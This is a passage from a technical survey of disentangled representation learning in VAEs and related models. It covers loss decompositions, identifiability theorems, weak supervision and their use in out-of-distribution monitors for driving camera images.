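γ |KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)) − C|

Here C is a target for the KL, and a large γ (1,000 in the paper) keeps the actual KL close to it. On dSprites, C rose steadily from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps. As C rises, the model can encode new factors one at a time while the earlier ones keep their dimensions, and the final model avoids the poor reconstructions of a fixed high β.

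On a coloured version of dSprites, separate latent dimensions controlled position, size, shape, rotation and colour, and the reconstructions were hard to tell from the originals. Burgess and colleagues judged this by looking at decoded images and reported no disentanglement scores. The schedule for raising the capacity also needs tuning by hand. *Closed-Loop Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement with β-VAE Distillation and Diffusion Probabilistic Feedback* (2024) argues that a hand-made schedule is hard to control across datasets and can hurt disentanglement, and uses a diffusion model to raise the capacity automatically.

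### Three parts of the penalty

Raising β penalises information of every kind, including information the decoder needs. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, therefore split the penalty into parts. Let q(z) be the average of q(z | x) over all training images, that is, the distribution of codes for the dataset as a whole, and let q(zⱼ) be the distribution of its j-th dimension alone. Because the prior treats the dimensions as independent,

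log [q(z | x)/p(z)] = log [q(z | x)/q(z)] + log [q(z)/∏ⱼ q(zⱼ)] + Σⱼ log [q(zⱼ)/p(zⱼ)]

The intermediate terms cancel, so this is true for any code. Averaging over images and codes turns the left side into the VAE's penalty and the right side into three quantities:

- **Index-code mutual information** is the information the code carries about which training image it came from.
- **Total correlation** measures the dependence between the latent dimensions, and is zero only when they are independent. For two jointly normal dimensions with correlation ρ it equals −½ ln(1 − ρ²), or 0.51 nats at ρ = 0.8.
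- **Dimension-wise KL** measures how far each dimension's overall distribution is from a standard normal.

Averaged over the data, the KL term in the VAE objective splits into three parts: the mutual information between the input and the latent code, the total correlation among the latent dimensions, and the divergence of each dimension from its prior. A β-VAE multiplies all three by β. Reconstruction depends on the mutual information, so a high β hurts it directly. Chen and colleagues' β-TCVAE multiplies only the total correlation by β and leaves the other two unchanged. Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE subtracts γ times the total correlation from the ordinary VAE objective. The two objectives are the same when β = 1 + γ, but the methods estimate the total correlation differently.

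Estimation is hard because q(z) involves every image in the dataset, while each training step uses a small batch. A code usually has a high probability under the image that produced it and almost none under the others, so a naive estimate from a random batch tends to come out too low. Chen and colleagues use a weighted estimate. For a dataset of N images, a batch of M and a code zᵢ drawn for image i of the batch,

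log q(zᵢ) ≈ log [(1/(NM)) Σⱼ q(zᵢ | xⱼ)]

where the sum covers the batch, including image i itself. The same approach works for each dimension separately. The estimate is still biased, but it requires no additional network.

FactorVAE trains a classifier alongside the VAE to estimate the total correlation between latent dimensions. It first shuffles a batch of codes by permuting the values of each dimension separately across the batch, which preserves each dimension's distribution but removes the dependence between dimensions. The classifier learns to output D(z), the probability that a code is real rather than shuffled, and the average of log [D(z)/(1 − D(z))] over real codes is the estimate. If the classifier can't tell real codes from shuffled ones, D is ½ everywhere and the estimate is zero. Kim and Mnih found batches of 64 large enough for a ten-dimensional code.

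In Chen and colleagues' experiments, β-TCVAE reached higher MIG scores than the β-VAE. It matched FactorVAE, and did better where FactorVAE's classifier was hard to train. Removing the penalty on index-code mutual information made no significant difference. This supports their view that the weight on total correlation is the one worth tuning, though *Disentangling Granularity* (2025) describes the role of the mutual information term as controversial.

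A low total correlation does not guarantee disentanglement. Kim and Mnih give the extreme case of a code that ignores the image. Its dimensions are independent noise, so its total correlation is zero. The equal mixture of two normal factors from the previous section also has a total correlation of zero, but it loses no information.

DIP-VAE, which *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (2017) introduced, also pushes q(z) towards the prior, but it does so through covariances, which are easy to compute from a batch. In the form given by *Disentanglement Challenge* (2019), the first version adds this to the ordinary KL:

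λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} Cov(μᵢ, μⱼ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ (Var(μᵢ) − 1)²

The first sum penalises correlated dimensions, and the second penalises any dimension whose variance isn't 1. The second version uses the sampled codes z instead of the means μ. The encoder's noise is independent across dimensions and doesn't change the covariances between them, so the two versions differ only in the second sum. An unused dimension has μ = 0 for every image, so the variance of its means is 0 and the first version penalises it. Its samples still have variance 1, so the second version doesn't penalise it for being unused.

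Covariance measures only linear dependence. If z₁ is standard normal and z₂ is its square, the two have zero covariance even though z₁ determines z₂. DIP-VAE's covariance penalty would miss this dependence, but a total-correlation penalty would capture it if total correlation is estimated well.

### Why the code lines up with the axes

Independence alone does not explain why VAEs often put factors on single axes. A standard normal prior is the same in every direction, so rotating the whole code, and having the decoder undo the rotation, would change neither the fit to the prior nor the reconstruction, but it would destroy this alignment.

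In *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) trace the alignment of latent dimensions with separate factors to a computational shortcut. For each image, the encoder outputs one σ per latent dimension, so the noise is independent across dimensions and the posterior q(z | x) has a diagonal covariance. If the encoder could output any covariance matrix, a model with a rotated latent space would score exactly as well on the training objective, but with a diagonal covariance it usually can't.

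Suppose a one-unit change in brightness moves the image by 10 units in pixel space, a one-unit change in rain moves it by 1, and the two movements are perpendicular. If each factor has its own dimension, the noise in the code causes an average squared error of

100σ₁² + σ₂²

For small σ, the KL depends on the noise mainly through ln σ₁ + ln σ₂, so a fixed information budget holds the product σ₁σ₂ at a constant k. The error is then smallest, at 20k, when rain has ten times as much noise as brightness. If the code is rotated by 45°, each dimension moves the image by √50.5 units, so both need the same precision and the smallest error is 101k. The rotated code can't reduce the noise on brightness without also reducing it on rain, which wastes precision.

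The general argument uses the decoder's Jacobian, whose columns give the change in the image per unit change in each latent dimension. At a fixed information budget, the smallest achievable reconstruction error grows with the product of the column lengths. Rotating the code changes those lengths but not the volume the columns span, and for a given volume the product is smallest when the columns are perpendicular. The diagonal posterior therefore pushes the decoder towards perpendicular columns.

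To test the explanation, Rolínek and colleagues gave a β-VAE a full covariance matrix and kept the rest of the method the same. On dSprites, its average disentanglement score, a variant of MIG, was 0.12, compared with 0.33 for the normal β-VAE and 0.09 for a plain autoencoder. The columns of its decoder were also much further from orthogonal. The derivation assumes that every dimension is either precise or unused, which held to a good approximation for more than 90% of training in all their tests.

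Allen replaces the approximation with an exact identity. For the best Gaussian posterior, with covariance Σ, and a decoder d(z) with pixel noise s²,

Σ⁻¹ = I + (1/(βs²)) E[JᵀJ − (x − d(z))ᵀH]

The off-diagonal entries of JᵀJ are the dot products between columns of J, and H contains the decoder's second derivatives. Forcing Σ to be diagonal does not worsen the objective if the right-hand side of the identity is already diagonal, as it is when the columns are orthogonal and the second term is also diagonal. But the identity only involves the sum of the two terms, averaged over the codes likely for that image, so non-zero off-diagonal entries can cancel. Allen gives this as one reason VAEs disentangle unreliably. A higher β may have a second benefit here, because it widens the posteriors and so applies the pressure towards diagonality over more of the latent space.

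Allen proves that orthogonality isn't enough either. If disentanglement means that each dimension controls a statistically independent component of the data, the size of one dimension's effect also can't depend on the values of the other dimensions. A decoder would break this condition if rain changed a bright image more than a dark one.

The newest test still encourages independent latents but removes the diagonal posterior. In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) first note that normalizing flows trained with an independent prior have the same total-correlation term as VAEs but generally don't disentangle. They then replace the diagonal posterior of a β-VAE with a flexible one, a flow, without changing the architecture or training procedure. The table shows average scores over ten seeds.

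| Model | DCI disentanglement, dSprites | MIG, dSprites | DCI disentanglement, Shape3D | MIG, Shape3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| FactorVAE | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| β-VAE with flow posterior | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

The last row has the worst scores, but it should have the best if independence were the main cause, because the flexible posterior can match the prior better. Penalising total correlation in addition to using a diagonal posterior still seems to help, but the effect is less clear. On Shape3D, the β-VAE's DCI score varied by ±0.30 between seeds, which is twice the difference between its score and FactorVAE's.

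Simon and colleagues also added an orthogonality penalty directly to flows. They did 720 training runs on artificial data with three, six or nine factors. Flows without the penalty failed to recover the factors, while flows with it often came close to perfect recovery, even when the factors were correlated. But the data came from functions whose Jacobians have orthogonal columns, so the experiment doesn't show whether real factors meet that condition.

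### Principal components and equal variances

A linear VAE with a diagonal posterior learns the same directions as principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction in which the data varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. In the notation of the first example, each column of the VAE's decoder has length √(λ − v).

Principal components are the factors only if the factors move the image in perpendicular directions. Rain may well not do so, because it also darkens the picture. Suppose brightness moves the image by (10, 0), where the first coordinate is overall light and the second is streakiness, while rain moves it by (−3, 1). Both factors are independent standard normals. With little noise, the linear VAE learns approximately

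z₁ = 0.96 × brightness − 0.29 × rain

z₂ = 0.29 × brightness + 0.96 × rain

This is the true code rotated by 17°. Its dimensions are independent and its decoder columns are orthogonal, so neither pressure can improve it. But a dry scene that is five standard deviations too bright shifts the "rain" dimension by about 1.5, and a monitor that reads that dimension would falsely report some rain.

Disentanglement also fails when two factors have equal variance. If brightness and rain both moved the image by 10 units in perpendicular directions, rotating the code would still leave two perpendicular columns of length 10, and the noise would do the same damage at every angle. Rolínek and colleagues trained a linear β-VAE on points from a rectangle whose two sides were the factors. When the sides were equal, the code had an arbitrary angle on each run, and the average disentanglement score was 0.51.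 The score rose to 0.76 when one side was 1.2 times as long as the other, and to 0.98 when it was 1.5 times as long.

A penalty on total correlation can help recover the original factors, as long as they aren't normally distributed. For example, two independent uniform factors with equal ranges fill a square. Rotating the square by 45° gives a diamond, where a point near the left or right corner must be near the middle vertically. The rotated coordinates are therefore dependent, so the penalty favours the original axes. If the factors are independent and normal with equal variance, the cloud of points is round and the penalty is the same at every angle.

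### Autoencoders on a grid

A plain autoencoder has no noise in its code and no prior, so it has no preferred axes. If the encoder applies any invertible transformation to the code and the decoder undoes it, the reconstruction stays the same. Sparse autoencoders break this symmetry with a penalty on the number or size of active entries. Restricting the entries to certain values can also break it.

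*Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues, 2023) gives each latent dimension its own short, learned list of permitted numbers. The model rounds the encoder's output for each dimension to the nearest number on that list, and the decoder receives only the rounded values. Rounding has no useful gradient, so training passes the decoder's gradient to the encoder as if no rounding had happened.

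If a latent space has two dimensions and each can take five values, those ten values define a grid of 25 codes. Each value appears in five codes, so changing it changes all five. The decoder can be simpler if that value means the same thing in each code, for example "heavy rain" at all five levels of brightness. The grid doesn't enforce this, because a sufficiently complicated network could assign images to the 25 codes in any order. Hsu and colleagues therefore add unusually strong weight decay, a penalty on large network weights, because they conjecture that the simplest mapping is close to the true one. In their tests, both the grid and the weight decay were necessary.

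On Shape3D, a quantised autoencoder scored 0.99 for modularity (each dimension encodes one factor). Its compactness score (each factor is encoded in one dimension) was 0.53, below β-TCVAE's 0.62, but modularity matters more for a monitor.

*Tripod* (Hsu, Hamid et al., 2024) combines a grid of permitted latent values with two penalties. The values are fixed and evenly spaced between −1 and 1, so the model doesn't have to learn them. The first penalty is on total correlation, which is estimated by placing a narrow normal distribution around each code in the batch, since the codes have no noise of their own. The second is on the decoder's mixed second derivatives, which measure how much a change in one latent dimension alters the effect of another. An autoencoder could reduce the original version of this second penalty by enlarging its codes, so *Tripod* divides it by the total size of the second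 derivatives.

Across four image benchmarks, Tripod averaged 0.64 for DCI disentanglement and 0.57 for completeness. Removing any of its three parts worsened its performance, as did combining the parts' earlier versions without Tripod's modifications. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) similarly combines discrete codes with FactorVAE's classifier.

A grid's limited range is a drawback for a monitor. If the highest permitted value stands for 30% rain, the rounded code for 60% rain can be no higher. A monitor could read the encoder's output before rounding, but Tripod also squeezes that output into the range from −1 to 1, so very different amounts of excess rain could end up almost indistinguishable.

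### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work replaces the VAE's decoder, which usually produces blurry images when the model is trained for disentanglement. A diffusion decoder, which removes random noise in steps guided by the code, can produce sharp images from a small code. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) pairs such a decoder with codes in which each factor gets a vector instead of a single number. On Shape3D and MPI3D, a set of robot-arm images, it exceeded the second-best method by 8% on the FactorVAE score and by 15.7–21.4% on DCI. DisDiff, one of the methods it beat, has the same encoder and decoder architecture, so the decoder alone can't explain the gain. The new method captured all six factors on Shape3D but three on Cars3D, a set of rendered cars.

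*Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) uses a relative of diffusion in which a network learns a continuous flow from noise to images. It also tests codes with more components than there are factors. On Shape3D, going from 10 components to 30 left informativeness at 0.999 but lowered completeness from 0.791 to 0.693. The code keeps the information about each factor but spreads it over more components, so an engineer who doesn't know the number of factors would have more components to label.

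Other work adjusts the pressures themselves:

- *Denoising Multi-Beta VAE* (2025) combines several values of β with a denoising step, to avoid the choice between disentanglement and image quality. It reports disentanglement comparable to or better than that of methods built for disentanglement alone.
- Allen lowered β from 1 to 0.001 during training on dSprites and got both sharp reconstructions and good disentanglement.
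- *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) penalises the number of connections between latent dimensions and outputs, through the Jacobian, and adds this to a VAE, a generative adversarial network and a diffusion model.

The entropy-ordered flows in *From Core to Detail* improve on VAEs mainly by giving more consistent results across runs. On dSprites, their MIG varied a tenth as much between seeds as the best VAE's. On Shape3D, the best flow reached a DCI score of 0.52 ± 0.03, against 0.42 ± 0.06 for β-TCVAE. However, it had a lower MIG than three of the VAEs because it spread each hue over two coordinates. A user without labels can't tell which runs are good, so low variation may be worth more than a slightly higher average.

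However, scores from different papers are hard to compare. β-TCVAE has a DCI score of 0.42 on Shape3D in that study and 0.65 in Simon and colleagues' table, and this difference is larger than the improvement reported for most new methods. Locatello and colleagues found in their large comparison that the random seed can matter more than the method even within one study.

The newer methods encode each factor as a vector instead of a single number, which also changes how a monitor would detect unusual values. With a single number, "too much rain" can be a value beyond one end of the training range. Vectors have no such range, so the monitor would need to measure distance from the training vectors. A large distance would indicate that the rain was unusual, but not whether there was too much or too little.

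## Why unlabelled data cannot determine the factors, and what supervision adds

The training pressures described so far can favour a disentangled code but cannot guarantee one. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved that no method trained only on unlabelled images can guarantee a disentangled code for arbitrary data.

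Let z be a list of two or more independent factors with a joint density. The theorem states that there are infinitely many invertible maps f with two properties:

- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z.
- Every coordinate of f(z) responds to every factor. Formally, ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, almost everywhere.

Suppose a process g turns the factors z into images. A second world could have factors ẑ = f(z), where f is invertible and mixes all the factors, and generate its images with g(f⁻¹(ẑ)). Both worlds produce the same images with the same frequencies, so no amount of unlabelled data can show which one is real. Yet an encoder that disentangles the factors of the first world completely entangles those of the second. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) contrast this with supervised learning in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, noting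 that even a simple nearest-neighbour classifier converges on the right answer given unlimited labelled data.

### A rotated Gaussian

The simplest case has two factors, rain a and brightness b, measured as deviations from their averages and distributed as independent standard normals. Their joint density is

(1/2π) exp(−(a² + b²)/2)

This depends only on a² + b², the squared distance from the origin, and a rotation leaves that distance unchanged. Turning the axes by 30° gives

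u₁ = 0.87a − 0.5b

u₂ = 0.5a + 0.87b

These are again independent standard normals, so a decoder that first undoes the rotation produces the same images from them.

A scene with extreme rain and average brightness has a = 4 and b = 0 in the original code, and u₁ = 3.46 and u₂ = 2 in the rotated code. The original code shows one unusual factor and the rotated code shows two, but the scene is 4 units from the origin in both. A monitor that used only this distance would raise the same alarm with either code. In this example, the ambiguity does not harm OOD detection, but it changes the result of OOD reasoning.

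### Why the proof covers other distributions

A plain rotation fails for two uniform factors, because it turns their square into a diamond whose coordinates are dependent. Linear independent component analysis (ICA), which recovers independent sources from weighted sums of them, relies on this kind of difference and works when the sources are not normal. But a VAE's networks are nonlinear, so they can reshape each factor before mixing it with the others. The proof does this in four steps:

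1. Replace each factor's value with its percentile, which is uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile with the value that has the same percentile in a standard normal distribution.
3. Multiply the resulting list by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) that has no zero entries.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, one coordinate at a time.

Only the third step mixes the coordinates, and it leaves them independent and standard normal, so the fourth step restores the original distribution exactly. For example, a scene might have rain at the 90th percentile and brightness at the 50th. The second step gives (1.28, 0), a 45° rotation gives (0.91, 0.91), and undoing the reshaping puts both coordinates at the 82nd percentile. Across all scenes, the new codes still fill the square evenly, so a penalty on total correlation cannot detect the mixing. Infinitely many matrices are suitable,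 so there are infinitely many such codes.

Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that nonlinear ICA has no unique solution in general. The theorem by Locatello and colleagues adds an explicit construction in which every coordinate depends on every factor. It assumes continuous, independent factors, but they expect a similar result for dependent ones.

### The experiment with 12,000 models

The theorem leaves open how well existing methods do on the images people actually use. Locatello and colleagues therefore trained six kinds of VAE on seven datasets, with six regularisation strengths and 50 random seeds for each combination, or 12,600 models in all. Every model had the same network architecture and ten latent dimensions. (The study of 14,000 models discussed earlier is an extension of this one.)

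On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. A run with a poor setting and a lucky seed often scored higher than one with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

The researchers found no reliable way to recognise the good runs without labels. No regularisation strength worked consistently well. The reconstruction error, the KL term, the full training objective and the total correlation showed no clear relationship with disentanglement. The researchers also tried choosing settings on a labelled dataset and transferring them to another. The transferred settings did at least as well as a randomly chosen model 59.3% of the time when judged by the same score, and 54.9% of the time when judged by a different one. Even with a good setting, users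 can't tell which seeds are good, so an engineer with unlabelled camera footage could train 50 β-VAEs and not know which one to put in the monitor.

The study also found that stronger regularisation generally made the sampled codes less correlated but made the encoder's means, which people use as the representation, more correlated. The exception was the first version of DIP-VAE, which penalises the covariances of the means directly. The means that a monitor reads may therefore be much less independent than the training objective suggests.

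### Can inductive biases solve the problem?

Locatello and colleagues themselves point out that real images have structure, and that a method's inductive bias may lead it to the right code. An inductive bias is a built-in preference among codes that fit the data equally well, such as the one created by the diagonal posterior of a VAE.

Shu and colleagues found further evidence of such biases in 864 models trained on Shapes3D. The supervision for each model targeted either the consistency or the restrictiveness of particular factors. Neither property implies the other, yet the two were strongly correlated across the models. The supervision didn't guarantee this, so Shu and colleagues attribute it to inductive bias, but don't know why the correlation is so strong.

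Biases of this kind explain why unsupervised methods sometimes disentangle benchmark images well. But a bias helps only if it matches the data. The diagonal posterior can favour the wrong code when rain also darkens the picture. Checking whether a bias suits a dataset requires some knowledge of the true factors, which unlabelled images don't provide. Nor do the biases fix the result in practice, since models with the same method, settings and data still differed widely between seeds.

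### Auxiliary variables and sparse changes

A model is identifiable if the distribution of its data determines its latent variables, apart from harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling them. The identifiable VAE (iVAE), which Khemakhem and colleagues introduced in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019), achieves this with an additional observed variable u. This could be a class label, the time, or a second kind of recording such as sound. The fixed prior p(z) becomes p(z | u), in which the factors are independent once u is known. The training objective becomes

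E[log p(x | z) + log p(z | u) − log q(z | x, u)]

A linear example shows why u helps. Suppose rain and brightness are independent and each has variance 1 in summer, but the variance of rain rises to 4 in winter. If a code is rotated by 45°, its two dimensions are uncorrelated in summer but have a correlation of 0.6 in winter, because their covariance is then (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 and each has variance 2.5. Only the original axes give independent dimensions in both seasons. In the nonlinear case, u has to change the factors' distributions in enough different ways to rule out every other mixture.

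*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) explains that, under these conditions, iVAE recovers the factors up to their order and a separate transformation of each one. That paper also calls the prior restrictive, because it cannot represent dependencies between factors that remain once u is known. The assumption fails, for example, if winter rain still tends to come with darkness. No real training run meets all the guarantee's other requirements, which *I Don't Need u* (2021) lists as infinite data, an infinitely flexible model, an encoder that can represent the true posterior, and training that finds the global optimum.

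Video offers another source of information. *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020) presents evidence that most factors in natural scenes barely change from one frame to the next, while a few change a lot. Its model, SlowVAE, builds this sparsity into the prior. If only brightness changes, by one unit, the true code moves by (0, 1). A code rotated by 45° moves by about 0.71 in both dimensions, so its total absolute change is about 1.41 instead of 1. A prior that favours sparse changes therefore favours the true axes over the rotated ones.

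This guarantee is stronger than iVAE's because it leaves only the order and signs of the factors undetermined. However, it depends on the assumed pattern of change, and the paper leaves the effects of a wrong assumption to future work. When a car enters a tunnel, the brightness changes suddenly and the windscreen stops getting wet, although it is still raining outside. If rain and brightness usually change together like this, sparsity provides little information for separating them.

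### Three grades of weak supervision

People can also supply limited information about the factors directly. Shu and colleagues analyse three ways of doing so:

| Supervision | Information supplied | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted labelling | The values of some factors | This image has 20% rain |
| Rank pairing | Which of two images has the higher value of a factor | It rains harder in the second image |
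| Match pairing | Which factors two images share | Both images have the same rain |

Restricted labelling requires measuring a factor, while the other two methods require only a comparison. Match pairing therefore suits factors that are hard to quantify, such as the style of a person's glasses. One monitor discussed later uses match pairing during training.

Shu and colleagues prove that each of the three methods guarantees consistency for the supervised factor, provided the trained model reproduces the joint distribution of the images and the additional information. The rain dimension then depends only on rain. None of the methods guarantees restrictiveness, so rain may also affect the other dimensions.

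Their counterexample has one factor that is an angle and two others that give a point in a disc, with all points equally likely. A model can encode the angle perfectly but store the point after rotating it by that angle. A rotated uniform disc is still a uniform disc, so the model matches all the images and all the labels for the angle. But changing only the angle also changes the other two codes. A monitor with a similar encoder would correctly flag an unusual value of the labelled factor, but might then wrongly flag the others too.

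Supervising every factor closes this gap, because consistency for all factors amounts to full disentanglement. Adding pairs in which only the factor of interest changes also closes it, by guaranteeing that factor's restrictiveness. Guarantees for overlapping groups also combine. If some pairs share rain and location and others share rain and traffic, training on both kinds guarantees consistency for rain alone, even though no pair shares only rain. In experiments with the corresponding rule for restrictiveness, five of six combinations behaved as predicted, and Shu and colleagues traced the exception to a training failure.

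Shao, Stelzner and Kersting (2022), in *Right for the Right Latent Factors*, identify another weakness of match pairing when it covers only some factors. The usual loss penalises the difference between the supervised codes of two matching images, so a code that is always zero makes the loss zero. In their example, the observation is the product of two factors, and the model leaves the first dimension empty and stores the product in the second. The product doesn't determine either factor, so the example violates the assumptions of Shu and colleagues. Camera images may also violate them, for instance if light rain is invisible at night.

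Shao and colleagues address this problem with a small number of labels. They require that one classifier can predict the factor from the latent dimensions assigned to it, and that a second classifier cannot predict it from the remaining dimensions. They tested this on coloured handwritten digits where each digit had a single colour throughout the training set. With 600 additional examples alongside 60,000 training images, the model learned to generate digits in colours they had not appeared in during training.

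### Ada-GVAE step by step

Match pairing normally requires someone to know which factors the two images share. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, removed this requirement. Their method, Ada-GVAE, needs only pairs in which some factors have changed and others have not, such as nearby frames of a video. Each training step works as follows:

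1. The encoder computes a mean and a variance in every latent dimension for both images.
2. For each dimension i, the method computes δᵢ, the KL divergence between the two images' distributions.
3. It sets a threshold halfway between the largest and the smallest δᵢ.
4. It treats dimensions below the threshold as shared, and gives both images the average of their two means and the average of their two variances there. The other dimensions keep their separate values.
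5. The decoder reconstructs both images from codes drawn from these distributions.
6. The method updates the networks with the ordinary β-VAE objective, summed over the two images.

Suppose the means are (0.2, 1.0, −0.5) for one frame and (0.3, −0.5, −0.4) for the next, and every standard deviation is 0.5. With equal standard deviations, δᵢ is the squared difference of the means divided by 2σ², which gives 0.02, 4.5 and 0.02. The first and third values are below the threshold of 2.26, so the method averages those dimensions, to 0.25 and −0.45, and leaves the second unchanged. The decoder can then get information about how the frames differ only from the second dimension. If they differ in brightness, the reconstruction improves most when that dimension contains all the information about brightness.

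The accompanying theorem guarantees disentanglement when the factors are continuous and independent, the images determine them smoothly, the data is unlimited and the number of changed factors is known. It also requires that, for any two randomly chosen pairs, each factor has some chance of being the only one that stays the same within both pairs. If rain and brightness always change or stay the same together, the theorem doesn't apply.

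In practice the number of factors that change within a pair is unknown, so the method estimates it with a threshold. The estimate is correct if the encoder is already disentangled, but there is no general proof that training will disentangle it. Even so, the method consistently beat the unsupervised ones on five datasets, including photographs of a real robot arm, and it did better when fewer factors changed per pair. The best β was usually 1, the value for an ordinary VAE.

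Locatello and colleagues also chose among their models without labels, using the reconstruction error on pairs. This addresses the selection problem from the 2019 study, because a model that shares the wrong dimensions cannot reconstruct both images well. But wrong information about the pairs can be worse than none. An older method that relies on labels for which factor changed performed worse when other factors had also changed.

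### Correlated factors

The impossibility theorem assumes independent factors, in which case a disentangled code is at least one of the best solutions, though training may not find it. However, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* that if the true factors are dependent but the prior treats the latent dimensions as independent, a model can match the data distribution only with an entangled code. A disentangled model with such a prior would generate combinations that rarely or never occur, such as heavy rain in bright sunshine, which lowers its likelihood.

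They then trained 4,260 models on images with one pair of factors correlated. For the unsupervised models, the table shows how hard it was to separate the correlated pair in the code, compared with the median for the other pairs. Higher scores mean more entanglement. The spread is the typical distance from a perfect linear relationship, as a fraction of the factor's range.

| Dataset and pair | Spread 0.2 | Spread 0.4 | Spread 0.7 | No correlation |
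|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Shapes3D: other pairs | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| dSprites: other pairs | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: two movements of the robot arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| MPI3D: other pairs | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

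The effect was large on Shapes3D and much smaller on the other two datasets. In models trained on strongly correlated Shapes3D data, one latent dimension typically followed the two factors as they rose together, and another followed departures from that pattern. Standard disentanglement scores, which average over all factors, didn't reveal the problem.

Such a code would make a monitor's alarms misleading. Suppose rain and darkness are standard normals with a correlation of 0.9, and the code contains their sum and their difference. A scene with rain two standard deviations above average and ordinary darkness is only 1.0 standard deviation from average on the sum, but 4.5 on the difference. The monitor would raise an alarm about the difference, which represents neither factor. The alarm would be reasonable, since the combination is rare even though neither factor is very unusual by itself,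 but an engineer who had labelled that dimension "rain" would wrongly conclude that the rain itself was that unusual.

The information is often recoverable. Träuble and colleagues closely examined a model trained on strongly correlated data. Its codes for images with unseen combinations of size and angle continued the pattern of the training codes. At the strongest correlation, a linear correction fitted to 100 labelled images reduced the entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17, and 10,000 labels reduced it only to 0.15. The correction could fail when a factor, such as colour, had no natural order, or when the correlated factors did not occupy two dimensions of their own.

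Ada-GVAE did better still, often reaching a perfect DCI disentanglement score even when the pairs preserved the correlation. But exactly one factor changed within each pair, which rarely happens in real footage. For example, clouds that bring rain also darken the road.

### Correlations hidden inside a label

Labels for the factors make it possible to allow for known correlations by requiring two codes to be independent only among images with the same label. For example, the rain and brightness codes may be correlated overall but must be independent among rainy images. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (Hu and Chen, 2026) shows that this requirement can destroy information when the label is too coarse.

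Their example is a motion sensor that records walking and running. "Walking" includes both strolling and brisk walking, and some users do more of one than the other. A "rain" label could have the same problem. Suppose drizzle falls at any hour but downpours mostly come at dusk. If the rain code distinguished drizzle from downpour and the brightness code recorded brightness, the two codes would be dependent among rainy images. Forcing them to be independent would therefore remove some information from at least one. The rain code might lose the difference between drizzle and downpour, which a monitor for heavy rain needs most.

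Hu and Chen's method, CoDID, searches for these hidden groups by clustering the codes, then enforces independence within each cluster instead of each label. Repeating the two steps naively can amplify errors, because bad clusters damage the codes, which then produce worse clusters. CoDID counters this by learning weights that preserve information during training and help it split mixed clusters.

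In one test, the models had to tell whether a coloured digit was odd or even after the correlations between digits and colours had reversed. Enforcing independence within each label gave 58.5% accuracy, compared with 79.2% for a plain supervised model and 85.2% for CoDID. Across seven datasets, CoDID beat the best competing method by an average of 7.8 percentage points. These figures measure prediction rather than the identification of unusual factors. CoDID makes labels more useful when factors are correlated, but it still needs a label for each factor.

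### Guarantees stop at the training range

All these identifiability results apply to an encoder only on its training distribution. Consistency and restrictiveness are defined as averages over that distribution, and Shu and colleagues' proofs compare the learned and true factors only within its range. "Infinite data" means infinitely many images from that same range. An encoder that mixes rain with brightness only above the training range, as in the earlier example, could therefore satisfy every condition.

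Gaps inside the training range can matter too. Shu and colleagues' rules for combining guarantees require a path between training scenes that changes one group of factors at a time and stays within that range. If every scene is either dry and bright or wet and dark, no such path connects the two kinds, and the rules can fail.

Träuble and colleagues' results on unseen combinations of factors are somewhat encouraging, but each factor stayed within its training range. Adding pairs of images at 60% rain would extend the guarantees to heavier rain, but those images would then be part of the training distribution.

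## What it means for a factor to be responsible for an out-of-distribution input

When a monitor reports that rain made an image OOD, there should be a way to check the report without relying on the monitor itself. Ramakrishna and colleagues supply a definition that allows this. Let P(T) be the distribution of the training images and P_f(T) the distribution of factor f's values in them. If an image I does not belong to P(T), then f is responsible when

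Label(I, f) ∉ P_f(T)

where Label(I, f) is the value of f in the image. If the training scenes covered rain from 0 to 50%, for example, rain is responsible for an OOD image with 60% rain. The definition refers only to the scene and the training set, so it can be used to grade any monitor, with or without a latent space.

A factor's value can fall in a gap inside the training range, so the simplest reading of "∉", that the value lies above the training maximum or below the minimum, misses some OOD values. *Out of Distribution Reasoning by Weakly-Supervised Disentangled Logic Variational Autoencoder* (Rahiminasab, Yuhas and Easwaran, 2022) describes a monitor trained on CARLA images with rain intensities of 0.002–0.003 and 0.005–0.006. An intensity of 0.004 is inside that range, but no training image had it. Counting every value with a low training density as OOD covers the gaps, but requires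 choosing a density threshold.

### New combinations of familiar values

Suppose every training image from city A shows rain and every one from city B shows sun. If the car then encounters rain in city B, the image is OOD because that combination never appeared in training. But rain and city B each appeared separately, so under the definition no factor is responsible.

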